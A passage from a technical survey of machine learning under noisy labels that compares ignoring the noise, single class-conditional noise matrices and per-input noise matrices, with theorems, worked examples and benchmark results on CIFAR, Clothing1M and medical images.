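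Im and Grigas reached a similar conclusion a year earlier using a cruder measure of noise, the cap ρ on ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x). They bound the excess error of noise-ignorant training above by 3ρ plus a shrinking term, and that of any method below by ρ/16. They call noise-ignorant training optimal because both bounds are proportional to ρ, but the bounds differ by a factor of 48. At ρ = 0.1, the irreducible part lies between 0.6 and 30 points. The upper bound also increases with noise that does no harm. If labellers flip 20% of the labels in both classes at every input, ρ is 0.4 and the upper bound exceeds 100 points, yet the noise never changes the best decision, so the irreducible error is zero.

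Im and Grigas conclude that, without further assumptions, more sophisticated corrections are unnecessary. In the worst case, training that ignores the noise does as well as any other method, but only because every other method fails too.

### Noise that never changes the best decision

Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune if the clean and noisy posteriors have the same most likely class at every input. They prove two theorems about when this happens.

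The first assumes that every input certainly belongs to one class. Immunity then holds exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of T(x) at every input, meaning that the correct label is more common than any single wrong label. With ten classes, this allows nearly 90% of labels to be wrong, for instance if 10.9% are correct and each wrong class gets 9.9%. But if all the errors for a class go to one other class, immunity fails as soon as they exceed half of its labels.

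The second theorem drops the assumption of certainty. Immunity for every possible clean posterior requires that the errors at each input spread evenly over the wrong classes, at a rate that is the same for all true classes. The rate may vary from input to input. If c(x) is the chance of each particular wrong label, the noisy posterior is then

η̃(x) = (1 − K·c(x))·η(x) + c(x)

Spreading the noise evenly shrinks all the clean probabilities by the same factor and adds the same constant to each, so the most probable class stays the most probable if c(x) is below 1/K. With two classes, evenly spread noise is purely instance-dependent noise. Earlier work showed that symmetric noise is sufficient for immunity, and Zhu and colleagues add that the even spread is also necessary.

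For example, suppose there are three classes, and labellers mark 20% of class 1 as class 2 but make no other errors. The noise transition matrix is diagonally dominant, with diagonal entries of 0.8, 1 and 1, so an input whose class is certain keeps its most likely label. But an ambiguous input with a clean posterior of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) has a noisy posterior of (0.32, 0.43, 0.25), so its most likely label changes from class 1 to class 2.

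Zhu and colleagues confirmed the first theorem on handwritten digits with evenly spread errors. A small neural network trained for ten passes over the data got 99.0% of test digits right with clean labels, 98.0% with half the labels wrong and 84.9% with 85% wrong. With 90% wrong, the correct label was no more common than any other, and accuracy fell to 9.1%.

Human annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so their errors are spread unevenly across the wrong labels. The weaker condition of a dominant diagonal may still hold for pictures that clearly show one thing. The view that noise can be ignored is therefore most plausible for datasets of easily recognised objects.

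### A linear classifier on frozen features

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained directly on noisy labels tend to do worse than methods designed for noise. They propose training in two steps. First, a network that has never seen the noisy labels turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. They then fit logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the features and the noisy labels without any correction for the noise. The labels cannot damage the features, and the linear classifier has too few parameters to memorise many errors.

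Their main experiment used DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, on two datasets relabelled by crowd workers. CIFAR-10N has ten classes, and about 40% of the labels in its "Worst" set are wrong. CIFAR-100N has 100 classes. They tuned the classifier on the noisy labels alone and did not enlarge the training set with altered copies of the images, as is common. Accuracy was 95.71% with the Worst labels, against 96.34% for ProMix, the best of the four leaderboard methods they compared. On CIFAR-100N it was 83.17%, against 73.79% for ProMix.

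The theory can explain the small loss. Zhu and colleagues estimated the clean and noisy posteriors by fitting one linear classifier to the clean labels and another to the Worst labels. From these estimates, they conjecture that the label annotators choose most often is wrong for at most 4% of images, even though 40% of the individual labels are wrong. This agrees with the drop in accuracy from 99.25% with clean labels to 95.71%. However, it is not independent confirmation, because the estimate and the accuracies come from the same kind of classifier on the same features.

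Comparing different kinds of noise at the same error rate is more informative. With 40% of labels wrong, the DINOv2 classifier reached 99.10% accuracy when the errors were evenly spread, 95.71% with the human errors and 93.35% with artificial instance-dependent noise. With 50% wrong, it reached 99.11% with evenly spread errors and 74.67% with artificial instance-dependent noise. As the immunity theorems predict, the damage depends much less on the overall error rate than on whether the errors concentrate on one wrong class at the same inputs.

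### How much of the result is due to the features

A weakness of the comparison with ProMix is that ProMix and the other leaderboard methods did not have DINOv2's features, which were learned from far more images than CIFAR contains. In their appendix, Zhu and colleagues show how much this matters by repeating the experiment with two other sets of features, both from a network called ResNet-50. One version was trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and the other on the CIFAR images alone, without labels.

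| Method | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100, clean labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 99.25% | 95.71% | 92.85% | 83.17% |
| Linear classifier, ImageNet features | 90.17% | 85.32% | 71.79% | 62.89% |
| Linear classifier, features from CIFAR images | 92.48% | 87.84% | 69.88% | 57.95% |
| ProMix | – | 96.34% | – | 73.79% |

With features learned from CIFAR images, the noise-ignorant classifier is 8.5 points behind ProMix on the Worst labels and nearly 16 points behind on CIFAR-100N. It would be behind even with perfect labels. The headline result therefore shows that DINOv2's features are good and that a linear classifier on them loses only a few points to human labelling errors when there are ten classes, but not that ignoring the noise works better than handling it.

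A fairer test gives every method the same features, as Zhu and colleagues did for a few loss functions and training rules designed for noise. On the Worst labels, a sigmoid loss raised accuracy from 95.71% to 96.66%, which is higher than ProMix's accuracy. On one of the milder CIFAR-10N label sets, training with mean absolute error cut the error rate by a third, from 1.33% to 0.89%. On CIFAR-100N, ordinary cross-entropy was the best of the five. So for human labels on strong features, ignoring the noise was either the best option or close to it.

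Later work with artificial noise is less favourable to this view. *LiLAW* (2025), which proposes weighting training examples by their difficulty, tested a linear classifier on pretrained features with 100 classes. Evenly spread errors in 40% of the labels lowered its accuracy from about 81% to 76%, and the weighting recovered about 0.9 points. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) fitted simple classifiers to the intermediate layers of a pretrained network and tested them on a kind of data absent from the training set. Their accuracy was 83.2% when trained directly on the noisy labels and 85.2% when images with suspect labels were treated as unlabelled.

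The largest drops in accuracy are on medical images. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, compared eight methods on the same frozen DINOv2 features, using skin-lesion photographs in eight diagnostic categories. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. A plain linear classifier fell from 62.2% with clean labels to 40.9% with 40% evenly spread errors, and to 48.1% when the errors went to similar-looking diagnoses. A plain two-layer network fell from 68.4% to 45.4% and 53.6%, respectively. The best method designed for noise scored 55.6% with evenly spread errors, about 10 points above the plain network. A different method was best with errors between similar diagnoses, scoring 56.7%, about 3 points above the plain network.

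The harm from evenly spread errors doesn't contradict the immunity theorem, because the theorem protects only the classifier with the lowest overall error. The most common diagnosis in the dataset has 12,875 images and the rarest has 239. If 40% of labels flip evenly, about 736 images of the most common class get the rarest class's label, while only about 143 images of the rarest class keep it. Losing a class this small barely changes overall accuracy, but the class makes up an eighth of balanced accuracy. The features are also weaker here, since a linear classifier with clean labels scores 62.2%, compared with 99.25% on CIFAR-10. Many lesions are therefore ambiguous to the classifier, and ambiguous inputs are the ones whose predictions moderate noise can change.

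Methods designed for noisy labels can do worse than the plain network. Co-Teaching, for example, scored 35.1% with errors between similar diagnoses, far below the plain network, and never predicted three of the rare classes correctly. With clean labels, the method that did best under evenly spread errors was 5 points worse than the plain network. Someone who does not know how noisy the labels are, or what kind of noise they have, could lose accuracy by choosing the wrong correction. This is a practical argument for ignoring the noise that holds regardless of the theorems.

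### Limits of worst-case optimality

The lower bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Im and Grigas apply to the hardest problem in a very wide class. A method that makes a correct assumption about the noise can do much better on the problems that satisfy it. In the earlier example with ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1 at every input, noise-ignorant training predicts the less likely class where η is between 0.5 and 0.67. If η is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this affects a sixth of inputs and raises the error rate from 25% to 27.8%. A method that assumes class-conditional noise can estimate the two rates and correct the threshold, which removes all of the added error.

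The same example shows how pessimistic the ε term can be. The signal strength is zero for a sixth of the inputs, so the bound allows an irreducible excess of nearly 17 points. The actual excess is only 2.8 points because the affected inputs are all fairly ambiguous. Near-optimality in the worst case is therefore weak evidence of how noise-ignorant training compares with a correction on a particular dataset.

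A second limit is the size of the model. The upper bound contains √(V/n), and a network that can fit any labelling of its n training images has a V of at least n. The bound is then above 1 and guarantees nothing. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on a small version of DINOv2, then continued training the whole network. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the extra training raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. With the Worst labels, it lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 67.4%, because the network could now memorise the wrong labels. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 64.8%. Ignoring the noise worked only while the noisy labels could influence a small number of parameters, and that restriction also rules out the gains from fine-tuning on clean labels.

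### When the best classifier is hard to compute

The guarantees also assume that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels. Under Massart noise, which caps the flip probability at some b below one half, that classifier would be very good. Diochnos gives a short argument for a finite family that contains the true rule. If every label flips with probability b, the true rule disagrees with fewer labels in a large enough sample than any poor rule does. Massart noise flips fewer labels. Restoring one label to its correct value removes a disagreement from the true rule and at most one from any other, so the true rule still disagrees with fewer labels than any poor rule. The number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2b)², so raising the cap from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies it by nine.

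Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be much harder than collecting the data. Diochnos shows this for monotone conjunctions, which predict "positive" when all of a chosen set of yes-or-no features are present. Minimising their disagreements with an arbitrary labelled dataset is NP-hard, because any instance of vertex cover, a classic hard problem on networks, can be written as such a dataset. He adds that this rules out only one approach. Other algorithms learn the same rules efficiently, even with uniformly random flips, by checking statistics for each feature separately.

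According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), nobody knew until recently whether an efficient algorithm could learn halfspaces, the linear classifiers of learning theory, with even 49% error when the cap on flips was 1%. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs. Its error on noisy labels is at most slightly above the cap b, but this bound can be far above the lowest possible error. If labellers flip 30% of the labels for 1% of the inputs and none elsewhere, the true halfspace disagrees with 0.3% of the labels, while the algorithm is only guaranteed to keep its error to about 30%.

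That gap is probably unavoidable in general. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove that if a problem called Learning with Errors is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of the cap, even when the best halfspace has almost no error. Learning with Errors is the problem of telling random numbers from the slightly noisy outputs of a hidden linear formula in modular arithmetic. The proof converts samples from this problem into labelled points, which follow a halfspace with Massart noise if the formula exists and have random labels if it does not. An efficient algorithm with lower error could tell these two cases apart, and so solve Learning with Errors. The result covers algorithms that output any efficiently computable classifier, so switching to a neural network does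 not avoid it. Modern encryption standards rest on related lattice problems, and recent attacks on them pose no immediate threat, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

These hard cases use specially constructed inputs, and better-behaved data are easier to learn from. For Gaussian inputs, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the two classes are similar in size, but slows down as one becomes rare. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) shows that if a gap separates the classes, reaching an error near the cap is no harder under Massart noise than under uniformly random label flips.

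In practice nobody minimises the error count directly. Logistic regression minimises a smooth, convex penalty, which is fast but can lead to a different classifier from the one with the fewest errors when the family of classifiers is restricted. Menon and colleagues cite a proof that linear classifiers trained with such penalties can do no better than random guessing, even under symmetric noise. The data in that proof are constructed too, and the failure did not occur on CIFAR because DINOv2's features separate the classes so well. With weaker features, the theorems about minimising errors do not guarantee that logistic regression will find the classifier they describe.

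## The view that one noise matrix for the whole dataset is enough

If labelling errors depend only on the true class, 90 numbers describe the noise in a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, whereas a separate matrix for each training image would require 4.5 million. Few supporters of this view think real errors follow the assumption exactly. But supporters argue that researchers can estimate 90 numbers accurately, sometimes provably, and that using them to correct for the noise helps even when it also varies within a class.

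One matrix is especially useful when labellers mislabel more than half of one class, because a two-class classifier that ignores the noise would then never predict that class.

### Backward and forward correction

Loss correction builds a known noise matrix into training. Natarajan and colleagues derived it for two classes in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to deep networks with any number of classes in 2017. The method has two versions, backward and forward.

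Backward correction changes the penalties. For each input, list the loss the model would incur under each possible label, and multiply this vector by the inverse of the noise matrix. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the matrix and its inverse are

T = [0.7, 0.3; 0.1, 0.9]  and  T⁻¹ ≈ [1.5, −0.5; −0.17, 1.17]

where a semicolon separates the rows. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, the ordinary losses are −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for a positive label and −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for a negative one. The corrected losses are

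- positive label: 1.5 × 0.22 − 0.5 × 1.61 ≈ −0.47
- negative label: −0.17 × 0.22 + 1.17 × 1.61 ≈ 1.84

A truly positive example gets a positive label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 ≈ 0.22, which equals the loss under its clean label. A truly negative example gets a positive label 10% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.1 × (−0.47) + 0.9 × 1.84 ≈ 1.61, which also equals its clean loss. On average, training on noisy labels with the corrected loss is therefore the same as training on clean labels with the ordinary loss.

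The averages match, but individual losses become more extreme. The gap between the two losses grows from 1.39 to 2.31, because the inverse divides it by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ = 0.6. The loss also has no lower limit, because the term −0.5 × (−log(1 − p)) goes to minus infinity as the model's probability p for a positively labelled image approaches 1. A network that can memorise its training labels can therefore keep lowering its loss by pushing p towards 1 on these images.

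Forward correction applies the matrix to the model's predictions and keeps the loss function unchanged. The model estimates the clean posterior, the matrix converts this estimate into a prediction of the recorded label, and the loss compares that prediction with the recorded label. In the same example, the predicted probability of a positive label is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58. The loss is −log 0.58 ≈ 0.54 for a positive label and −log 0.42 ≈ 0.87 for a negative one. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the noisy posterior. If the matrix is correct and invertible, this happens only when the model's output equals the clean posterior, so the matrix is not needed after training. Forward correction does not require inverting the matrix and never produces a negative loss.

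### Estimating the matrix

Patrini and colleagues took the matrix from a network's outputs at likely anchor points, so the network's overconfidence carried over into the estimate. *Dual T* reduced this error in 2020 by replacing part of the calculation with a count. In the earlier example, a network gave an image that was certain to be positive a 0.99 chance of a positive label, when the true chance was 0.7. Counting labels shows that 70% of the images the network predicts to be positive have positive labels, as do 10% of the rest. Weighting these shares by the network's probabilities gives 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69.

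Better estimates of the noise matrix produced more accurate classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread errors in half the labels, accuracy was 55.9% without correction, 65.3% with forward correction using the older estimate, and 69.9% using the new one.

*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, from September 2026, relies entirely on the counting approach described earlier. It estimates the row for class j as follows:

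1. Split the noisy data into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a two-class model to score how likely each input is to carry the label j.
3. On the second half, rank the inputs by score. Try every cutoff that accepts at least a minimum number of inputs, and keep the one with the largest share of j labels among the accepted inputs.
4. Count all the labels among those inputs. If 80% are j and 5% are k, the row gets 0.8 in column j and 0.05 in column k.

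The minimum in step 3 matters because the share of j labels fluctuates by chance when the cutoff accepts very few inputs. As the cutoff accepts more, the share levels off near the true Tⱼⱼ, then drops once it also accepts inputs from other classes. The paper recommends accepting as many inputs as possible before the share drops.

A second version replaces the ranking with a series of classifiers. Each incurs a penalty of 1 for accepting an input with a label other than j and a smaller penalty c for rejecting any input. A low c makes the classifier selective. The algorithm tries a grid of values for c and again keeps the selection with the largest share of j labels.

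The guarantee covers every entry in the row at once. If the selection comes from separate data and accepts m inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ no entry is off by more than

C · (R + E) + √(2 log(K/δ)/m)

R is the smallest share of examples from other true classes that a selection of the required size could contain. It is near zero if class j has enough examples that almost certainly belong to it. E is how far the learned selection's share of labels other than j exceeds that of the best possible selection. The factor C is 2 divided by the gap between Tⱼⱼ and the highest probability with which any other class receives the label j. A small gap makes contamination hard to notice, because examples from another class are labelled j almost as often as true members are. With ten classes and 20% evenly spread errors, C is about 2.6. If 45% of class j's examples are labelled as another class,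 and 45% of some other class's examples are labelled j, C is 20.

The average error over the entries of the matrix was small in most of the paper's tests:

| Data and model | Noise | Anchor-point method | Ranking version | Cost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 20%, evenly spread | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 45%, to one class | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
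| Handwritten digits, neural network | 20%, evenly spread | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 45%, to one class | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 26 letters, random forest | 20%, evenly spread | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 26 letters, random forest | 45%, to one class | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Satellite images, random forest | 20%, evenly spread | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Satellite images, random forest | 45%, to one class | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

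The largest gain is on the letters data. An error of 0.044 is poor for these data, since a matrix that gave all 26 labels the same probability would have an error of about 0.059. On the satellite data, which have only 6,435 examples, the new methods do no better than the old one when the labelling errors go to a single class.

The guarantee is much looser than these results. For the cost version with ten classes, 300 accepted images and 95% confidence, the chance term alone is about 0.24. The proof for the ranking version has a larger constant, so the chance term drops below 1 only after about 19,000 accepted images, while half of CIFAR-10 has 3,000 images per class. The theory is more useful for showing that the chance term does not depend on the number of input dimensions. In a test with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the new methods' errors stayed flat while the anchor-point method's error grew.

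All of these experiments used artificial noise from a fixed matrix, so they show how well the estimator works when the assumption is true. When the assumption is false, the count reflects only the easiest inputs. If labellers never mislabel those, the estimate is the identity matrix and the correction does nothing.

### Why recent work still makes the assumption

Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, assume class-conditional noise in Neyman–Pearson classification, which caps the error rate for chosen classes, such as the share of malignant tumours classified as benign, and minimises the other errors. Enforcing the caps correctly requires the clean class probabilities, so ignoring the noise can do harm even when the noise leaves the most likely class unchanged.

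In one of their simulations, the error cap for class 0 was 5%, and 5% of the labels in each recorded class were wrong. With 10,000 training examples, a method that ignored the noise misclassified only 1.7% of class 0 and, as a result, misclassified 45.9% of class 1. Their method misclassified 5.0% of class 0 and 27.8% of class 1.

The assumption makes this possible even when the matrix is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the clean posterior follows logistic regression on known features. With two classes, the noisy posterior is then an S-shaped curve that levels off at ρ₋ and 1 − ρ₊ instead of 0 and 1, so fitting the curve gives both rates. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each example's true class and updating the matrix and the regression. If the flip probabilities could vary freely with the input, the curve could take almost any shape, and fitting it would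 give no information about them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic as well as tractable. They cite a 2008 study of crowdsourced language labels by Snow and colleagues and an appendix to *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023). The appendix describes two simple noise models and how to fit them, but does not test whether real errors follow them. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on real data also use artificial noise from a fixed matrix, and they leave instance-dependent noise to future work. Their choice is therefore better evidence that the assumption is convenient than that it is accurate.

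Sesia and colleagues report more relevant evidence in their main text, where they study conformal prediction. This method gives a set of possible classes for each input and uses a held-out sample to make the sets contain the right class with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. When that sample has wrong labels, the standard method needlessly enlarges the sets to cover the errors too. They tested a correction on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They drew one label per image, and 4.6% of these differed from the original CIFAR-10 label. Their noise model had one parameter and treated every wrong label as equally likely, which they admit may not match how people err. Even so, the corrected sets were smaller than the standard ones and still reached the 90% target.

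This is a success with human errors, but it was an easy test of the assumption. Few labels were wrong, and the target was an average over all images, so sets that were too small for some images could be offset by larger sets for others.

Forward correction helped less on Clothing1M, the collection of web-scraped product photographs. In the *Dual T* experiments, it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 69.9% with the older estimate and 70.2% with the new one. That is a gain of about one point, compared with 14 points on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise. A poor fit between one matrix and the real errors would produce this pattern, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

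In *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021) reached 77.8% accuracy on Clothing1M with a single matrix. They train one output layer to predict the noisy labels and another to predict the clean ones through forward correction. They estimate each class's row of the matrix by averaging the noisy-label layer's probabilities over images verified to belong to that class. For images whose class is certain, this estimates the class's average noise and so avoids the bias towards easy examples.

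The method also trains directly on the verified labels, of which Clothing1M has about 47,000, and relabels images during training. Without relabelling, it reached 77.1%, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier method with verified labels and 73.7% for an earlier single-matrix method with verified labels. Kye and colleagues suspect that the matrix counteracts instance-dependent noise "to some extent". Their result is consistent with that, but it does not separate the matrix's contribution from that of the verified labels.

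### What averaging costs

Using the average rates ρ₊ = 0.25 and ρ₋ = 0.2 for inputs a and b leaves both misclassified, as shown earlier. The corrected posterior is (η̃ − 0.2)/0.55:

| Input | True η | Noisy posterior | Corrected with average rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20/0.55 ≈ 0.36 | (0.40 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.34/0.55 ≈ 0.62 | (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.4 |

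Both probabilities are further from the truth than before the correction. Dividing by 0.55 widens the gap between the two inputs' probabilities, which was already in the wrong direction. Forward correction with the average matrix would arrive at the same values, however much data it was trained on.

Averaging the flip probabilities does not harm decisions when the difference between them is the same for every input, because the correct threshold on the noisy posterior, (1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x))/2, depends only on that difference. If labellers have flip probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 on sharp X-rays and 0.45 and 0.25 on blurry ones, the threshold is 0.4 for both kinds and for their average. The corrected probabilities are still inaccurate. For a and b the differences are 0.3 and −0.2, so the condition does not hold.

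An inaccurate matrix can also work for inputs whose true class is certain. The average rates for a and b put the threshold at 0.475, so an input that is certainly positive is classified correctly as long as fewer than 52.5% of the labels for inputs like it are flipped. The limit for these inputs is 50% when the noise is ignored, so the correction adds little.

One matrix of average flip rates is enough to work out class proportions, such as how common a disease is rather than who has it. If 30% of inputs are truly positive, and the flip probabilities average 0.25 over the true positives and 0.2 over the true negatives, then 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 36.5% of labels are positive, however the errors are distributed within each class. Solving for the true proportion gives (0.365 − 0.2)/0.55 = 30%, which is exact.

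Where averaging does introduce bias, defenders of a single matrix can reply that separate estimates may be even less accurate, because an estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose the error rates of individual dog photographs vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of s. Using 0.2 for every photograph gives an average squared error of s², and a class average estimated from 5,000 photographs has negligible variance. An unbiased estimate from n photographs with the same error rate has a variance of about 0.16/n, even when all the clean labels are known. The class average is therefore more accurate when s is below 0.4/√n, which is 0.08 for groups of 25 photographs and 0.025 for groups of 250.

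The strength of this argument depends on how much the noise varies. If error rates are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, as in the earlier pooling example, s is about 0.115 and a separate estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one with about a dozen dogs. In practice it would take more dogs, because the clean labels are unknown and no group has exactly the same error rate throughout. Having more classes also favours the single matrix, as Zhu, Song and Liu's results on CIFAR-100 suggested.

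## The view that a separate matrix should be estimated for each input

If error rates differ between inputs, a single average matrix is wrong for most of them, and more data does not reduce this mismatch. Supporters of this view conclude that a noise model must let the matrix T(x) vary with the input x. They accept that noisy labels cannot determine an unrestricted T(x), so they add an assumption about how it varies. Most of their methods also need some inputs whose true class is nearly certain, because the noisy posterior approximates a row of the matrix only at those inputs.

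Four methods published between 2020 and 2022 show the main assumptions researchers have tried. A 2026 method called MIND applies similar ideas to labels produced by AI models.

### Part-dependent noise

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, start from evidence that people recognise objects by their parts. They assume that each part has its own noise matrix, and that an image's matrix is a weighted average of the matrices for its parts:

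T(x) = h₁(x)P¹ + h₂(x)P² + … + hᵣ(x)Pʳ

The weights h are never negative and add up to one, so the result is always a valid noise matrix.

Suppose photographs of cats, dogs and horses have two parts, a face and an outline. Labellers rarely misjudge faces but often misjudge outlines. One photograph shows mostly outline, so its weights are 0.3 for the face and 0.7 for the outline. Each cell below gives the probabilities of the labels "cat", "dog" and "horse", in that order.

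| True class | P¹ (face) | P² (outline) | T(x) = 0.3P¹ + 0.7P² |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.67, 0.295, 0.035 |
| dog | 0.05, 0.95, 0 | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.705, 0.105 |
| horse | 0, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 | 0.035, 0.155, 0.81 |

The chance that labellers call this photograph a cat if it shows a dog is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.19.

A three-class matrix has six free entries, so separate matrices for 50,000 photographs have 300,000. The two basis matrices have 12 between them, and each photograph adds one weight, since its second weight is one minus the first. With ten classes, separate matrices have 4.5 million free entries, while two basis matrices have 180, plus the 50,000 weights. If the weights come from the images alone, the labels are needed only to estimate the 180 matrix entries.

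Xia and colleagues get the weights from the images as follows:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels and use it to turn each image into a list of features.
2. Find r "parts" in feature space such that a weighted average of them reproduces each image's features as closely as possible. This gives the weights.
3. Find likely anchor points for each class. The noisy posterior at each one is a row of its T(x).
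4. Choose the part matrices whose weighted averages best match those rows.
5. Combine the part matrices into a T(x) for every image, and use it to correct the training.

The crucial assumption is that the same weights rebuild both an image and its noise matrix. It would fail if, for instance, labellers judged animals almost entirely by the face, even when the face filled little of the picture. This failure could not be detected from the noisy labels.

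Step 4 needs at least r anchor points per class, and their weights have to differ enough. Suppose two anchor dogs have outline weights of 0.1 and 0.2. In the example above, labellers call them cats 7% and 9% of the time. If the network's estimate of the second figure is 11%, solving the two equations gives 0.43 instead of 0.25 for the outline matrix, so an error of 0.02 becomes an error of 0.18. Anchor points may well have weights this similar, because they are clear examples and probably all consist mainly of the easy parts.

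Xia and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may be too strong, so they add a learned correction matrix to every T(x). On CIFAR-10 with artificial noise in half the labels, this raised accuracy from 49.1% to 54.0%, which suggests the original estimates were probably inaccurate. Because all images share the same correction, it cannot fix errors that differ between them. Even without it, the method outperformed the best single-matrix method, which reached 42.6%, and training with no noise correction, which reached 38.9%. On the web-scraped photographs of Clothing1M, the gain over the best single-matrix method was much smaller, 71.7% against 71.0%.

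### Transitions from the best label

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, replace the clean label with the Bayes-optimal label, the most probable class at x. Barring ties, each input has only one Bayes-optimal label, even when several clean labels are possible. The noisy posterior at x is therefore exactly the row of the Bayes-label transition matrix for that label. This removes the ambiguity that made T(x) unidentifiable, but they still have to find that label.

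An upper limit on the flip probabilities is enough to identify the best label for some inputs. If no flip probability exceeds ρmax, and the noisy posterior gives class y a probability above (1 + ρmax)/2, then y is the best label. With two classes, this follows from the threshold in the first section, (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. That threshold is highest when ρ₊ is 0 and ρ₋ is ρmax, so an input whose noisy posterior is above (1 + ρmax)/2 is above its own threshold for any flip probabilities within that limit.

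Yang and colleagues train a network briefly on the noisy labels and use it to select images that pass this test. They then train a second network to output a matrix for each selected image, so that the row for the inferred label predicts the recorded label. Finally, they freeze the second network and train a classifier on the whole dataset, using forward correction with each image's own matrix.

In their experiments the noise was capped at 0.6, so the guarantee requires a noisy posterior above 0.8. They set ρmax to 0.3 instead, which lowers the threshold to 0.65 and admits more images but gives up the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, 98% of the 27,983 inferred labels were still right with 10% noise, as were 94% of the 8,029 inferred with 50% noise.

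A more serious weakness is that the selection excludes the images with the highest estimated error rates. The method selects an image only if its best label has an estimated probability above 0.65, so its estimated error rate is below 0.35. The second network never trains on images that labellers seem to get wrong more often than that, yet it has to estimate matrices for them. Yang and colleagues expect it to generalise if the same visual patterns cause errors in both groups. But if people make most of their mistakes on hard cases, the selected images are a poor guide to the rest.

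The estimated matrices helped in the tests. With 30% noise on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on the selected images reached 67.4% accuracy, and using that classifier to relabel the whole dataset gave 70.7%. The full method reached 78.8%, compared with 75.4% for the method based on part-dependent noise. On Clothing1M, the full method reached 73.4%.

### Similar matrices for similar inputs

Cheng and colleagues assume that inputs with similar features have similar matrices, rather than restricting T(x) to a mix of a few matrices. They use Yang and colleagues' rule to select confident examples, then train a classifier together with a layer that outputs T(x). The training loss includes a penalty on the squared distance ‖T(xᵢ) − T(xⱼ)‖² between the matrices of near neighbours with the same recorded label.

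Smoothness makes the estimates more stable, but it does not solve the identification problem, because using the identity matrix at every input is perfectly smooth and still fits the data. Cheng and colleagues argue that their assumption should determine T(x) given infinite data, but they do not prove it. The confident examples rule out the identity solution, and those examples depend on Yang and colleagues' cap on the noise.

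The penalty also pushes the matrices of near neighbours apart when their recorded labels differ, which is harder to justify. Cheng and colleagues reason that different labels must come from different rows, but each row stands for a true class. If labellers call 20% of a certain kind of dog "cat", two nearly identical dogs of that kind can get different labels by chance from the same row of the same matrix.

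The method still did well. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the version that weights neighbours by distance reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for forward correction with one matrix. On Clothing1M it reached 73.3%.

### Learning from the images as well

In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) make an assumption about the images instead of the matrix. They assume that the true class helps to cause the image. A house number, for example, determines the digits on a plate, and a camera then photographs the plate in some light and from some angle. Labellers see the photograph and record a label. In symbols, with Z for hidden factors such as lighting and font,

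P(X, Ỹ, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z) · P(Ỹ | Y, X)

The last factor is T(x), the matrix for input x. If an image's class helps determine its appearance, images of the same class should resemble each other. The way images group together then provides information about their true classes that labelling errors cannot affect.

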